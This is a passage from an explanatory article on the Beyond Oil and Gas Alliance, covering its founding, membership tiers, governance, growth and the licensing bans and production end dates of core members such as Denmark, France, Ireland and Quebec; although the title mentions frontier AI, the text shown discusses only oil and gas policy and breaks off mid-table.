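# The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance: a club of states against new extraction, and what it suggests for restraining frontier AI

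## What is the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, and why does it target production?

The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance (BOGA) is a voluntary group of national and regional governments that want a planned end to oil and gas production. Denmark and Costa Rica launched it in November 2021 at COP26, the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow. According to BOGA's *Our Members*, the most committed participants, called core members, promise to stop offering new oil and gas licences and to set an end date for existing production that fits the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Two looser tiers, associate members and friends, include governments that have gone part of the way. The licensing pledge covers any government permission to explore for or produce oil and gas in a given area, whether a country calls it a licence, a concession or a lease. An end date is the year after which a government allows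 no oil or gas production on its territory.

Both promises concern extraction. Policies that limit the extraction of fossil fuels, rather than their use, are called supply-side policies. They are less common than policies that act on demand, such as carbon taxes, efficiency standards and subsidies for electric cars. BOGA covers only "upstream" activity, meaning exploration, development and production, and excludes transport, refining and sale. A core member can therefore go on importing crude oil, running refineries and selling petrol. France joined as a core member on the first day, when fossil fuels still supplied two-thirds of the energy it consumed. Its minister for the ecological transition, Barbara Pompili, gave that figure in the launch release, the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *11 National and Subnational Governments Launch The Beyond Oil & Gas Alliance* (2021).

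### From licence to production

Oil and gas reach the market through a series of steps that can lie many years apart. The rules differ from country to country, but the order is much the same:

1. **Licence.** The government divides its land or seabed into blocks and offers some of them to companies, often in a round with a closing date. The winner of a block gets the right to search there, usually for a fixed number of years.
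2. **Exploration and discovery.** The company surveys the rock and drills test wells, many of which find nothing worth producing. After a discovery it drills more wells to measure what is there.
3. **Development approval.** If the field looks profitable, the company submits a plan to the government. Most of the money follows approval, because that is when the company pays for platforms, production wells and pipelines.
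4. **Production.** Oil or gas flows, commonly for decades, until the field stops covering its costs or the company's permission runs out.

A halt to new licences leaves existing ones in force, so companies that hold them can still carry a discovery through to production. Quebec produced no oil or gas when it joined BOGA, but it had 182 active exploration permits covering 32,000 square kilometres, according to Digital Journal's *Quebec becomes first North American member of new climate alliance*. In Denmark, new oil fields were starting up while the country's climate minister used the alliance to argue for a phase-out at the 2024 summit, according to the Danish news outlet doi.dk's *Harsh criticism of Danish double standards in dispute over oil phase-out* (2024). The critics were right that this looked inconsistent, but if those fields lay under licences older than the Danish halt, Denmark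 had broken neither of its promises.

The end date acts on the last step. Neither promise obliges a core member to refuse a development plan for a field that a company found under an old licence, though a strict reader might stretch the current wording, which asks for a "pathway" as well as a date, to cover this case. This gap matters because BOGA's founding declaration cites the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, for the finding that a path to net zero emissions by 2050 requires no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved for development as of 2021. That cutoff applies at the third step, approval for development, so a government could keep its licensing promise and still approve fields that the IEA's path excludes.

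The alliance begins with licences largely because refusing new ones is the cheapest way to stop, since it leaves no holder to compensate, whereas a government that takes away an existing right may have to pay for it. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2025), a think tank, studied how arbitral tribunals have ruled on investors' claims against states. It concluded that creating no new exploration and production rights is "the single best way" to prevent new arbitration risks. It also advises governments to announce the end date long in advance and to avoid official statements that investors could take as encouragement. IISD has hosted BOGA's secretariat, so it is not a disinterested party, but its legal reasoning doesn't depend on sympathy for the alliance.

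Ending new licensing reduces production slowly. Denmark cancelled its eighth licensing round and all later ones in December 2020. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies paper *Denmark's phase-out of upstream oil and gas* argued that the decision would shape how companies managed and invested in ageing fields, but that its effect on Danish output in 2030 and 2050 would probably be much smaller than it first appeared.

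### Why limit supply as well as demand?

The Paris Agreement commits its parties to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C. It does not mention coal, oil or gas, as Piggot and Erickson (2018) pointed out in *How the Paris Agreement can take on fossil fuel supply*. Van Asselt and Newell (2022), in *Pathways to an International Agreement to Leave Fossil Fuels in the Ground*, found that none of the treaties and decisions underlying the international climate regime recognised a need to cut fossil fuel production. Governments first agreed to transition away from fossil fuels in 2023, at COP28. Standard emissions accounting adds to this gap by assigning the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil to the country that burns it, so an exporter can meet its national target while opening new fields.

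The Production Gap Report, a series that the UN Environment Programme has supported, compares governments' total planned fossil fuel output with what climate limits allow. BOGA's founders relied on the 2019 edition, which found that oil output needed to fall by 4 per cent a year to 2030 and gas output by 3 per cent, while government plans implied that fossil fuel production as a whole would grow by 2 per cent a year. The latest edition, produced in 2025 by researchers at IISD and two other institutes, calculates that governments plan to produce 120 per cent more fossil fuel in 2030 than a 1.5 °C path allows, and 77 per cent more than a 2 °C path allows. The excess over the 1.5 °C path is 31 per cent for oil, 92 per cent for gas and 500 per cent for coal, which is outside BOGA's scope.

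In the declaration, the founders justify limiting supply by pointing to lock-in. Investment in production brings with it infrastructure for supplying and consuming the fuel, and once a country has paid for that infrastructure, it has reason to keep using it past 2050. If it stops early, it is left with stranded assets, meaning investments that lose their value before they have paid for themselves. This is their answer to the objection that the gap between plans and limits doesn't justify a ban, because the extra fields will close anyway if demand falls. The founders add that a clear policy direction gives companies more certainty and frees resources for other industries. BOGA presents these as reasons to act on supply alongside demand.

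A harder objection is that if one country pumps less, the world price rises slightly and its competitors have a reason to pump more. Van Asselt and Newell accept that this can happen when countries act without coordination, and they take it as a reason for governments to act together. They argue that cooperation also helps each government trust that the others are acting too. They add that if market forces alone determine who stops extracting, the result may be unfair, because the burden may fall hardest on the countries least able to bear it.

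Van Asselt and Newell also address the green paradox, the worry that producers who expect limits later will race to extract now. They think a different response is more likely. Credible limits would lead people to expect high fossil fuel prices, and that expectation would draw investment into alternatives and reduce consumption. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and high prices would also reward any producer who has accepted no limit. The argument is much weaker for a small group of governments but gets stronger as the limits cover more of the world's production, which is why the two scholars use it to argue for eventual global coverage.

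### The founding

Several governments had already acted on their own. France and Belize announced moratoria on oil and gas in December 2017, followed by Denmark and New Zealand in early 2018 and Ireland in September 2019. In December 2020, Denmark went further and agreed to end fossil fuel extraction by 2050. A broad majority in parliament supported the agreement, despite the revenue and jobs at stake. According to the IEA's *Denmark's oil and gas exploration ban*, North Sea production had brought in around EUR 0.8 billion in revenue in 2019, and the industry supported about 4,000 jobs, directly and indirectly.

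In August 2021, Reuters reported on documents describing a Danish and Costa Rican plan for an alliance of governments that would set a date for phasing out oil and gas production and stop giving permits for new exploration. Dan Jørgensen, the Danish climate minister, told Reuters that very few countries had taken such steps and that he hoped the alliance would inspire others. The Costa Rican newspaper The Tico Times, in *Costa Rica & Denmark want to end exploration of fossil fuels*, called the level of support unclear and backing from Saudi Arabia or Russia unlikely. It also noted that Costa Rica's own bill to permanently ban oil and gas exploitation had not yet reached a vote.

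BOGA launched in Glasgow on 11 November 2021 with eight governments as core members: Costa Rica, Denmark, France, Greenland, Ireland, Quebec, Sweden and Wales. California, New Zealand and Portugal joined as associate members, and Italy joined as a friend. Accounts from the day differ on whether to count Italy as a founder. The Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities counted the eleven core and associate members, while IISD included Italy and counted twelve governments. BOGA's own history refers to "12 founding members and friends", which is consistent with both counts.

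Regions could join alongside states because membership depends on control over licensing. Wales, for example, had received its licensing powers from the UK government in 2018 and had granted no new licences since, according to its deputy minister for climate change, Lee Waters.

BOGA has four stated objectives, which BOGA's *Redefining Climate Leadership* sets out at greater length:

1. Strengthen climate ambition by bringing oil and gas production into line with the Paris temperature goals.
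2. Put fossil fuel supply on the international agenda and promote dialogue about a managed and just phase-out.
3. Build on the momentum of the governments that moved first, and offer a home for new commitments so that others follow.
4. Create an international community in which governments can help one another carry out a phase-out.

Only the first of these is about how much oil and gas is extracted. The rest are about persuasion and mutual help, so the barrels that members forgo are an important but incomplete measure of the alliance. Four days after the launch, de la Garza (2021) noted in the TIME magazine article *Why Keeping Oil and Gas in the Ground Is Still Controversial* that many big producers had not joined.

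### How it is run, and what binds its members

Two co-chairs lead the alliance. Costa Rica and Denmark were the first, but Costa Rica lost its place after a change of policy, and Denmark now shares the role with Quebec. Ministers make strategic decisions at an annual meeting and hold extra meetings when needed. Ireland hosted the meeting at COP30 in 2025, and BOGA reports that ministers there joined a call for a roadmap on the transition away from fossil fuels. A secretariat handles daily business, organises regular meetings of members, friends and funders, and advises on strategy. IISD was its first permanent host.

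Governments and foundations fund BOGA. Its listed supporters include the Danish and Swedish governments, the Sequoia Climate Foundation, the Global Methane Hub, Bloomberg Philanthropies and the KR Foundation. A separate BOGA Fund helps countries in the Global South plan their own transitions. It began with $10 million and doubled to $20 million in 2024–2025, by which time it had five country programmes. The fund is small compared with the revenues at stake. By the IEA's figure, Denmark alone earned about forty times as much from the North Sea in a single year.

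The BOGA declaration is not a treaty. Its signatories "support" a just and equitable transition and "commit to working together to facilitate effective measures", but the text contains no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties. The promise to stop licensing is in the separate conditions for core membership. One advantage of a treaty is that it normally needs ratification, usually with a vote in parliament. Van Asselt and Newell list others: breaking a legal obligation does more damage to a state's reputation, and domestic courts can more easily enforce it. A BOGA member that resumes licensing breaches no international obligation to the other members.

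Any legal force the commitments have comes from national law. Ireland's climate minister, Eamon Ryan, said at the launch that the country's 2021 Climate Act had left no legal basis for granting new licences, so a later government would have to change the Act to reopen exploration. A policy that rests on a minister's decision is easier to undo, so IISD advises governments to phase out production through legislation rather than executive orders.

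BOGA is a club, meaning a group of willing states that adopt commitments for themselves without waiting for universal agreement. A treaty campaign, by contrast, tries to get states to negotiate a new, legally binding agreement. One example is the civil society initiative for a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began in 2020, a year before BOGA launched in Glasgow.

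## What does each membership tier require?

Every government that joins BOGA must sign its declaration, but the declaration contains no deadlines, so a member's real obligations depend on which of the three tiers it joins. A core member promises to stop licensing and to name an end date, while a friend can keep issuing licences without setting an end date.

### Core members

Only a government that controls oil and gas licensing can be a core member. The two promises are serious for a government with oil still in the ground, but they leave much unspecified.

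The largest gap is probably for fields already under licence. When BOGA launched, E&E News reported in *International alliance forms to quit oil and gas* that the alliance does not call for hard bans on new drilling permits. That matters in places like the United States, where a company that has leased land still needs a permit for each well. Ten months later, in *From Creation to Delivery*, a paper for the campaign group Oil Change International, Ioualalen (2022) set out what civil society groups wanted from the alliance. The paper asked members never to approve another fossil fuel project, even in areas they had already licensed.

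BOGA asks for a "Paris-aligned" end date but lets each government choose the year. Denmark chose 2050 and France 2040, and Spain promised when it joined to end production before 2042. Ioualalen cites an analysis that says wealthy countries with diversified economies would have to stop much earlier, by 2034 for a 50 per cent chance of staying within 1.5 °C and by 2031 for a 67 per cent chance. By that measure, Denmark's date is 16 to 19 years late and France's is six to nine. Sharing out the remaining production differently would give different years, and the Paris Agreement, whose temperature goal is a range, has no formula for choosing between them. Core members whose dates are a decade apart can therefore both call them Paris-aligned.

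The commitments do not cover refining, consumption or imports. Imports became contentious within months, when Russia invaded Ukraine and European governments looked for other suppliers. Ioualalen objected to two steps that did not break any BOGA commitment: the European Union had signed a statement supporting Norway's continued exploration for oil and gas, and France, a core member, was considering new capacity to import liquefied natural gas.

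A core member doesn't have to stop using public money to support drilling abroad, although a government can qualify as an associate by doing so. BOGA calls its tiers "cumulative", but a core member's halt to licensing already meets the associate conditions, which require only one qualifying measure.

### Associate members and friends

An associate member must also control licensing. It has to take at least one of five steps, which BOGA lists as follows, in slightly longer wording:

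1. Implementing significant measures that help to reduce the supply of oil and gas, including partial moratoria, for example offshore, on fracking or in protected areas.
2. Implementing ambitious reform of domestic subsidies, as part of a plan to end support for oil and gas exploration and production within a Paris-aligned period.
3. Signalling an interest in developing short- and long-term Paris-aligned commitments on production before 2025.
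4. Ending international public finance for exploration and production abroad.
5. Ending public finance for fossil fuel research and development.

A government needs to take only one of these steps, and they differ enormously in how much it gives up. An offshore moratorium can close most of a country's promising acreage, while ending research funding might save money. A government could meet the fourth condition by ending its financing of foreign drilling, even if it held a large licensing round at home soon afterwards.

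The weakest option is to signal an interest in making commitments before 2025, which requires no change of policy. BOGA tied this option to the cycle in which countries revise their nationally determined contributions (NDCs), the climate plans they submit under the Paris Agreement. The date has passed, so new applicants can no longer use the option, but it is still in the rules. The rules don't cover what happens to a government that qualified this way and then made no commitment.

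BOGA has also softened the wording around the list. In its launch release, the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities described associates as governments that "will have taken significant concrete steps". An older version of the rules, in BOGA's *Who We Are*, lists subsidy reform that a government has "implemented" and foreign finance that it has "ended", while the current list uses "implementing" and "ending". On a natural reading, a government can now qualify while a reform is still under way.

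The rules for friends, by contrast, have become stricter. At first a company, a bank, an Indigenous people or a campaign group could become a friend by signing the declaration. BOGA now reserves the tier for governments with power over licensing that are "working towards policy measures" on oil and gas supply, and it has a separate category, partners, for intergovernmental institutions. A friend still doesn't have to adopt any particular measure or finish one by a set date.

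Kenya shows how much room this leaves. It announced its support for BOGA in November 2022, a month after its government said it planned to fast-track oil fields in the South Lokichar basin. Argus Media's *Cop 27* (2022) put the planned output at 120,000 barrels a day. When Kenya formally joined, the Danish ministry's announcement said the country was developing its own oil reserves.

### A worked example

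When New Zealand helped to found the alliance, it had banned new offshore exploration but still offered licences on land and had no end date. According to Ioualalen, the ban came in 2018, and the country went on issuing licences in the Taranaki region and defending them in court.

The state controls its own licensing, so all three tiers are open to it in principle. Its offshore ban is a partial moratorium, the first of the five associate options, so it can join as an associate without changing its subsidies, foreign finance or research budget. It cannot join as a core member because it is still licensing and has no end date.

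To move up, it would have to do two things:

- end new licensing on land, so that no part of its territory remains open to new rounds;
- set a date, with a pathway towards it, after which all production stops, including production from fields that are already running.

With either one alone, the state would be an associate and could remain one indefinitely. If it repealed the offshore ban, it would lose the measure that qualified it, but it could in theory stay an associate by taking another step on the list, such as ending finance for drilling abroad.

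### Reporting and review

Members largely judge for themselves whether they are keeping their promises. BOGA's account of how it works includes no duty to report progress and no procedure for reviewing it. Members and friends meet regularly, so they can question one another, but any pressure of that kind happens in private.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign organisation, broadly supports BOGA. Its July 2025 briefing, *La Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance*, recommended regular reports on members' progress and deadlines, as well as a monitoring mechanism to prevent backsliding. These recommendations suggest that BOGA probably had no such measures at the time.

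NDCs could help with this. Ioualalen proposed that members write their production limits into these plans, which would bring the limits into a process that governments already use to assess progress under the Paris Agreement. When he wrote, Costa Rica was the only one of the eight core members whose latest NDC mentioned its moratorium. BOGA has since begun working with the NDC Partnership, which helps governments with their climate plans, to help members include phase-out measures in the newer round of NDCs, but it does not make this a condition of membership.

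### Who has joined

BOGA grew from 12 governments to 24 in its first two years and then stopped growing. The table shows its membership at three points. The first column includes Italy, and the second follows Ioualalen. The third follows BOGA's own undated list, which must be later than 5 December 2023, when Spain and Samoa joined.

| Tier | Launch, 11 November 2021 | September 2022 | After COP28, December 2023 |
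|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Costa Rica, Denmark, France, Greenland, Ireland, Quebec, Sweden, Wales (8) | The same eight | The same eight, plus the Marshall Islands, Portugal, Samoa, Spain, Tuvalu, Vanuatu, Washington State (15) |
| Associate | California, New Zealand, Portugal (3) | The same three | California, New Zealand (2) |
| Friend | Italy (1) | Finland, Italy, Luxembourg (3) | Chile, Colombia, Fiji, Finland, Italy, Kenya, Luxembourg (7) |
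| Total | 12 | 14 | 24 |

BOGA's account of its work in 2024 and 2025 mentions a larger fund and new partnerships but no new members, so the same 24 governments probably still belonged in late 2024. New Zealand has since left, so the total is now 23 unless another government has joined or left with little publicity.

Belize is the most likely candidate. Its sustainable development minister, Orlando Habet, declared its membership at a conference of small island states in Antigua and Barbuda. But in the interview that accompanies Greater Belize Media's *Belize takes steps away from oil and gas dependency*, he said that "nothing has been signed as yet" and that discussions were continuing. BOGA requires every member to sign its declaration, so Belize had not joined at that point. It does not appear on BOGA's list.

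Sources differ on when Kenya joined the alliance. Argus Media reported on 16 November 2022, during COP27, that Kenya, Tuvalu, Chile and Fiji had joined as friends. *350.org Welcomes Fiji, Tuvalu, Kenya And Chile As New 'friends'*, a statement from the climate campaign group, listed the same four countries. But AFP's *Alliance to phase out hydrocarbons struggles to attract members* (2022), published the same day, counted only Chile and Fiji, and reported that representatives of Kenya and Tuvalu had told the conference that their countries intended to join later.

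AFP was right about Kenya, which promised support in 2022 and joined as a friend in December 2023. The Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *Danish-led alliance for phasing out oil and gas adds new members* (2023) named Kenya, Spain and Samoa as that summit's new members on 5 December 2023, and the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance's *News & Events* page lists the same three. Denmark co-chairs the alliance, so its ministry should know who joined.

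### Do members move up?

BOGA defends easy entry by arguing that governments tend to become more ambitious once they join, and it says the tiers give them "the means and motivation to increase ambition over time". A government that cannot yet give up licensing can still meet others that have, get advice from the secretariat and perhaps receive money. The BOGA Fund's first two recipients, Kenya and Colombia, were both in the friends tier, so neither would have been in BOGA if it had admitted only core members. Power Technology's *Anti-oil and gas alliance strengthens as COP28 negotiations falter* singled them out as countries of the Global South with significant oil and gas reserves.

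Critics worry that a government will take credit for joining and then make no further progress. At the launch, Ioualalen told The Irish Times' *Cop26* that the bar for entry was "quite significant" and that the alliance was not a greenwashing exercise. By September 2022 he was warning that it could become one. He demanded that BOGA set a deadline for associates to meet the core conditions or leave, and that it close the friend tier to any government that controlled licensing and was not actively developing policy in line with BOGA's aims.

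Both sides are predicting how members will behave, so the number of members that have moved up a tier is useful evidence. Portugal is the only clear case, having joined as an associate member in 2021 and become a core member at COP27 a year later.

Washington State's earlier status is less certain. Argus Media reported that it, too, had "upgraded" from associate status at COP27, but it was missing from Ioualalen's list of members two months earlier. A longer version of the AFP story, carried by Trends MENA, described Portugal as a former associate but Washington State only as a new core member. If Washington State was ever an associate, it was probably one for only a few weeks, which is very little time for membership to have changed its policy.

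Tuvalu is a possible third promotion, but it more likely entered directly as a core member. Argus Media and 350.org counted it as a friend in 2022, before it appeared among the core members. However, AFP reported that Tuvalu, like Kenya, had only announced an intention to join, and AFP turned out to be right about Kenya.

On the strict count, one of the ten governments that have belonged to a lower tier, Portugal, has moved up. On the generous count, three of twelve have. None of the nine governments in the lower tiers on BOGA's list after COP28 had changed tier since joining, and California, New Zealand and Italy had been in theirs since the launch.

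Most of the core tier's growth came from states that joined it directly. Spain, Samoa, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands all seem to have done so, and the three Pacific states had no oil or gas production to give up. This is poor evidence that joining a lower tier leads states to make stronger commitments later. Even Portugal's move up to the core tier is weak evidence, since it might have made the same commitments outside the alliance.

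The count doesn't show that a deadline would have worked better. At the end of 2024, the cut-off in BOGA's associate rules, a deadline would have applied to only two governments, California and New Zealand. California may have been close to qualifying for the core tier. Ioualalen credited it with a target of ending extraction by 2045, which would have left new licensing as the main obstacle. New Zealand was moving away from qualifying. A deadline might have pushed California into the core tier, or BOGA might have lost both associates.

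With New Zealand gone, California is the only associate left, so the demand for a deadline now applies to one government. The friend tier has seven members. BOGA now requires friends to be "working towards" measures on supply, which comes close to what Ioualalen asked for, but the rules contain no test of whether a friend is doing so.

BOGA may have to decide whether Colombia can remain a friend. Colombia's previous government stopped awarding exploration contracts and joined as a friend shortly before COP28. Abelardo de la Espriella, who became president in August 2026, promised to revive exploration. According to AP's *Fossil fuel transition coalition presses ahead after Colombia's exit* (2026), the country has already left a separate coalition on moving away from fossil fuels that it had helped to found. His policy seems hard to reconcile with working towards limits on supply, and BOGA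 has no published procedure for removing a friend that isn't doing so.

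## What have core members done about licences and end dates?

BOGA lets each government decide which licences stop, what happens to the old ones and when production ends. Costa Rica has relied on a moratorium since 2011. The other 14 core members range from Denmark, which pumps tens of thousands of barrels a day, to Pacific states with no oil or gas industry.

### Denmark's 2020 agreement

On 3 December 2020, Denmark's Social Democratic government agreed with five other parties to cancel the country's eighth licensing round and end oil and gas extraction by 2050. Denmark was then the largest oil producer in the European Union, and no larger producer anywhere had set an end date, according to the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *Denmark introduces cutoff date of 2050 for oil and gas extraction* (2020). The parties also promised companies stable terms until 2050 and committed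 Denmark to lead a global campaign on the role of producing countries.

The eighth round already had only one applicant left, because Total, the French company now known as TotalEnergies, had pulled out in October 2020, according to OE Digital's *Denmark to End Oil and Gas Exploration and Production by 2050*. PE Media Network's trade-press article *Denmark's oil and gas bans* argued that companies were exploring so little that hardly anyone would care about the ban. That is a fair description of 2020, when the pandemic had depressed oil prices. But a permanent ban also keeps companies out when prices recover, so the lack of applicants that year understates what Denmark gave up.

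The ban has exceptions. Denmark had awarded licences by four routes, and the agreement closed two of them. The closed routes are the seven licensing rounds, which had produced 93 licences, and a separate "open door" procedure, which had produced 27 (slides by Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet, *Fremtiden for olie- og gasindvinding i Nordsøen*, 2020).

The Danish Energy Agency's *Licences for oil and gas* describes two smaller routes to a Danish licence that remain. In a "mini round", a company applies for an area without an invitation, and rivals then have 90 days to apply too. A company that already holds a licence can also ask for a neighbouring block for geological or production reasons. Only 10 of the 130 licences the ministry counted came through these two routes. Denmark can now award new licences only west of longitude 6° 15' east, and it closed its land and inner waters to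 exploration in 2019.

BOGA asks core members to end "new concessions, licensing or leasing rounds", and it is unclear whether this wording allows the exceptions. Denmark complies if "rounds" applies to all three terms, because the state no longer invites bids. But if "new concessions" stands alone, a licence from a mini round would break the promise.

The end date limits what such a licence is worth. A company normally has six years to explore and can then get a production licence for up to 30 years, but never past 2050. If it won a licence in 2027 and used the full six years, it would have about 17 years left to produce. Parliament put these rules into the Subsoil Act on 14 December 2021, a month after BOGA's launch.

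### What Denmark gave up

Environmental groups wanted an earlier date. Dan Jørgensen, the climate minister, replied that stopping in 2030 or 2040 would have meant compensating companies for their investments, on top of the lost revenue. A single platform cost between DKK 1 billion and DKK 10 billion, he said in DKNyt's *Flertal stopper ny oliejagt i Nordsøen i 2050*. So the date was late partly because an earlier one would have cost the state more.

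The great majority of licences were also due to end before 2050, as the independent MP Sikandar Siddique pointed out that month in a question to the Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet. Consistent with this, the ministry expected the industry to spend about DKK 41 billion on removing platforms and closing wells, most of it in 2043, the year after the main licences expire.

Even so, the ministry estimated that the agreement's end date and cancelled round would together reduce future output by 9 to 15 per cent, or about 151 million barrels of oil equivalent (a unit that combines oil and gas by energy content). That is between three and four years of Danish production at the 2025 rate. The ministry warned of considerable uncertainty and did not say how much of the reduction would come from each measure.

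On the same assumptions, the ministry estimated that the state would lose DKK 13¼ billion in revenue up to 2050, a little over twice its North Sea revenue in 2019. This was equivalent to a permanent cost to the public finances of DKK 90 million a year. The ministry also expected GDP to be DKK 1¼ to 2¼ billion lower each year from 2028 to 2050. These are real costs for a small country, but modest beside the roughly DKK 540 billion the state had collected from the North Sea since 1972.

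Denmark's oil output has changed little so far. The country was producing around 70,000 barrels a day when the parties reached their agreement, according to S&P Global's *Denmark to end all North Sea oil, gas production by 2050* (2020), while OE Digital estimated 83,000 for 2020 as a whole. Output in 2025 was 27.45 million barrels, or about 75,000 a day, according to the Danish Energy Agency's *Danish Production of Oil, Gas and Water for December 2025*. The agency's *Danish Production of Oil, Gas and Water for April 2026* implies roughly the same rate.

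The agency expects production to rise before it falls. Its forecast, *Ressourceopgørelse og prognose* (Energistyrelsen, 2025), has oil peaking in 2030 at 6.4 million cubic metres, or about 110,000 barrels a day. The growth in 2025 comes largely from the Tyra complex, which reopened in 2024 after a rebuild that the government and industry had agreed in 2017. The forecast may be too high, since its 2025 figure of 86,000 barrels a day was about 15 per cent more than the fields produced.

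Companies can also still find new gas under old licences. A recent exploration well, HEMJ-1X, found gas that now flows through the Harald platform. Energistyrelsen raised its gas forecast for 2025 to 2029 by 13 per cent and attributes much of the increase to this discovery.

The end date already seems to discourage some investment. Each year the agency cuts by 15 per cent its estimate of the oil and gas that new technology could recover. It expects companies to have less reason to invest in such technology, partly because production must stop in 2050. The latest cut was about 11 million barrels of oil.

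### Extending Danish licences

The Energy Agency can extend an existing licence without breaking the 2020 agreement. In March 2026 it extended two expiring licences for the small Lulita field to the end of 2035 (DK Havenergi, *Danish Energy Agency extends Lulita permits until 2035*, 2026). New development is also possible. During the government negotiations of 2026, the agency approved INEOS's plan to produce oil and gas from the Hejre field, according to *Den danske regering tillader endnu mere klimaskadelig olie- og gasproduktion i Nordsøen*, an apparent Greenpeace text on the aggregator site HeadTopics. The text puts the resulting emissions at 47.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

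TotalEnergies wants a much larger extension, to 2050, of licences that run out in 2042. On 23 February 2026 the government said it would examine the idea for the sake of European energy security, according to Argus Media's *Denmark considers extending N Sea production licences* (2026). Samira Nawa, then climate spokesperson for the Social Liberals, called this "completely unacceptable". She became climate minister after the election, and by July her government was open to an extension, as B.T.'s *"Den grønneste regering" er åben for mere gas fra Nordsøen* (2026) reported.

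The money helps to explain why. Nordsøfonden, the fund that holds the Danish state's share in the licences, estimates that an extension would bring the state an extra DKK 26 to 48 billion, according to B.T.'s *Nordsøfonden ser milliardgevinst ved længere olie- og gaslicenser* (2026). That is two to nearly four times what the ministry thought the whole 2020 agreement would cost, although the two estimates rest on different assumptions. TotalEnergies estimates DKK 30 to 50 billion. Both Nordsøfonden and TotalEnergies have a stake in the fields. Nawa has suggested the state could lose money after paying to offset the emissions.

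Estimates of those emissions also differ. The ministry has estimated nearly 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2042 and 2050, compared with 1.4 or 2.1 million in TotalEnergies' two scenarios. The company assumes that the Dan field will close in 2040 and that it will make its operations more efficient, though B.T. reports it has no obligation to do so.

The government had still not decided in November 2026, when Nawa presented Denmark's phase-out plans at COP31. Danish campaigners welcomed the plans but wanted her to rule out an extension. John Nordbo of the aid organisation Care said in B.T.'s *Grønne stemmer efterspørger klart nej til mere nordsøolie* (2026) that Denmark would otherwise undermine its chance to lead by example.

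An extension to 2050 would probably break neither of Denmark's promises to BOGA, since it involves no new licensing round and production would still end by 2050. But it would let fields that now have to close in 2042 run for eight more years. The expiry of the old licences therefore limits Danish production more tightly than the 2050 end date does, and 2050 is a politically convenient date for TotalEnergies to request.

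### France, Spain and Ireland

France passed its law on 30 December 2017. It bars new exploration permits and requires new and renewed production concessions to end by 1 January 2040, but a company can get a later end date if it shows that it could not otherwise recover its costs. Companies that already held exploration permits kept them, along with the right to a concession if they found oil or gas. Total used such a permit to drill off French Guiana about a year later and found no oil. When the law passed, France produced around 15,000 barrels a day, roughly 1 per cent of what it consumed.

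Spain's climate law of May 2021 bans new exploration authorisations, research permits and production concessions on land and at sea, and bars existing concessions from running past the end of 2042. When the law passed, Spain was producing less than 1,000 barrels of oil a day, and its main offshore platform, Casablanca, was about to close.

Ireland's 2021 Climate Act ended new licensing, but companies that already hold an exploration licence can apply to move on to production. The developer of Barryroe, an oil discovery off the south coast, was one of these companies. In 2023 the minister refused it the next permission it needed, saying it had not shown it could finance the project. A better-funded company might have got further. The Act also sets no end date for Corrib, the gas field that accounts for all current Irish production. Corrib will probably close well before 2050 anyway, because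 it is running out of gas.

### Quebec's revoked licences

Quebec went furthest on existing rights. Premier François Legault announced in October 2021 that the province would give up oil and gas extraction for good. The law that followed in April 2022 bans exploration and production, revokes the licences companies already held, and requires those companies to close their wells and restore the sites.

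Quebec set aside about C$100 million for compensation and its share of the clean-up. It based the compensation on what companies had spent on exploration rather than on the value of the oil or gas in the ground. The gap between the two could be enormous, because the province has large shale gas deposits that no company had brought into commercial production. Several licence holders, including Questerre Energy and Utica Resources, went to court, arguing that they had been expropriated without fair payment.

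An earlier case gave Quebec some encouragement. In 2011 the province revoked permits beneath the St Lawrence River without paying compensation. Lone Pine Resources, an American company, sought more than C$100 million from Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement, but the tribunal rejected its claim in November 2022. That ruling doesn't settle the later lawsuits, which concern far more land and rest on Quebec and Canadian law. Denmark avoided these disputes by letting its licences run, but its fields may therefore produce for decades longer.

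### Greenland, Portugal and Sweden

Greenland stopped issuing exploration licences in the summer of 2021, a few months after a new government took office, through a policy decision rather than a law. Four existing licences, held by two small companies, remained valid because the government had to respect them as long as the holders kept exploring. One licence holder and its partners have since planned to drill in Jameson Land, on the east coast. Greenland has never produced oil commercially. Geologists think there may be billions of barrels offshore, but decades of exploration have not found a field worth developing.

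Portugal had no production either, and its last exploration projects had collapsed or ended by 2020. Its climate framework law, dated 31 December 2021, prohibits new concessions for exploration or production. Parliament had approved the law a few days before BOGA launched.

Sweden joined as a core member at the launch and later changed its minerals law to ban the extraction of coal, oil and natural gas from July 2022. There was almost no extraction to stop, because the country's only commercial oil production, on the island of Gotland, had ended in the early 1990s.

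### Members with limited powers

Wales and Washington State each control licensing in only part of the area people associate with them. The Welsh government controls only onshore licences, and in December 2018 it announced that it would issue no more. The UK government still sets oil and gas taxes and licenses the seabed off the Welsh coast, where the Welsh government could object to a licence but not refuse it.

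Washington State has jurisdiction over its own land and the sea out to three nautical miles. The US government has jurisdiction beyond that line and on federal land inside the state. State law has long prohibited oil and gas leasing along the Pacific coast, and a 2019 act banned fracking. Neither law is a general ban, so the wider promise the state made when it joined BOGA seems to rest on policy.

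The Marshall Islands, Samoa, Tuvalu and Vanuatu have full control over their territory but no oil or gas industry. Their membership commits them not to start one.

### Did the policy or the membership come first?

The table leaves out Costa Rica. Joining dates are for the core tier, and the end dates come from each member's own rules.

| Member | Main measure | Joined | End date | Output at adoption | Existing licences | Legal form |
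|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Agreement, December 2020; law, December 2021 | November 2021 | 2050 | 70,000–83,000 barrels of oil a day, plus gas | Continue; extensions possible | Statute |
| France | December 2017 | November 2021 | 2040, with an exception | About 15,000 barrels a day | Continue | Statute |
| Ireland | July 2021 | November 2021 | None | Gas from one field | Continue; can lead to production | Statute |
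| Spain | May 2021 | December 2023 | 2042 | Under 1,000 barrels a day | Continue | Statute |
| Portugal | December 2021 | November 2022 | None | None | None active | Statute |
| Sweden | July 2022 | November 2021 | Immediate ban | None or negligible | Little left to treat | Statute |
| Greenland | Summer 2021 | November 2021 | None | None | Four continued | Policy |
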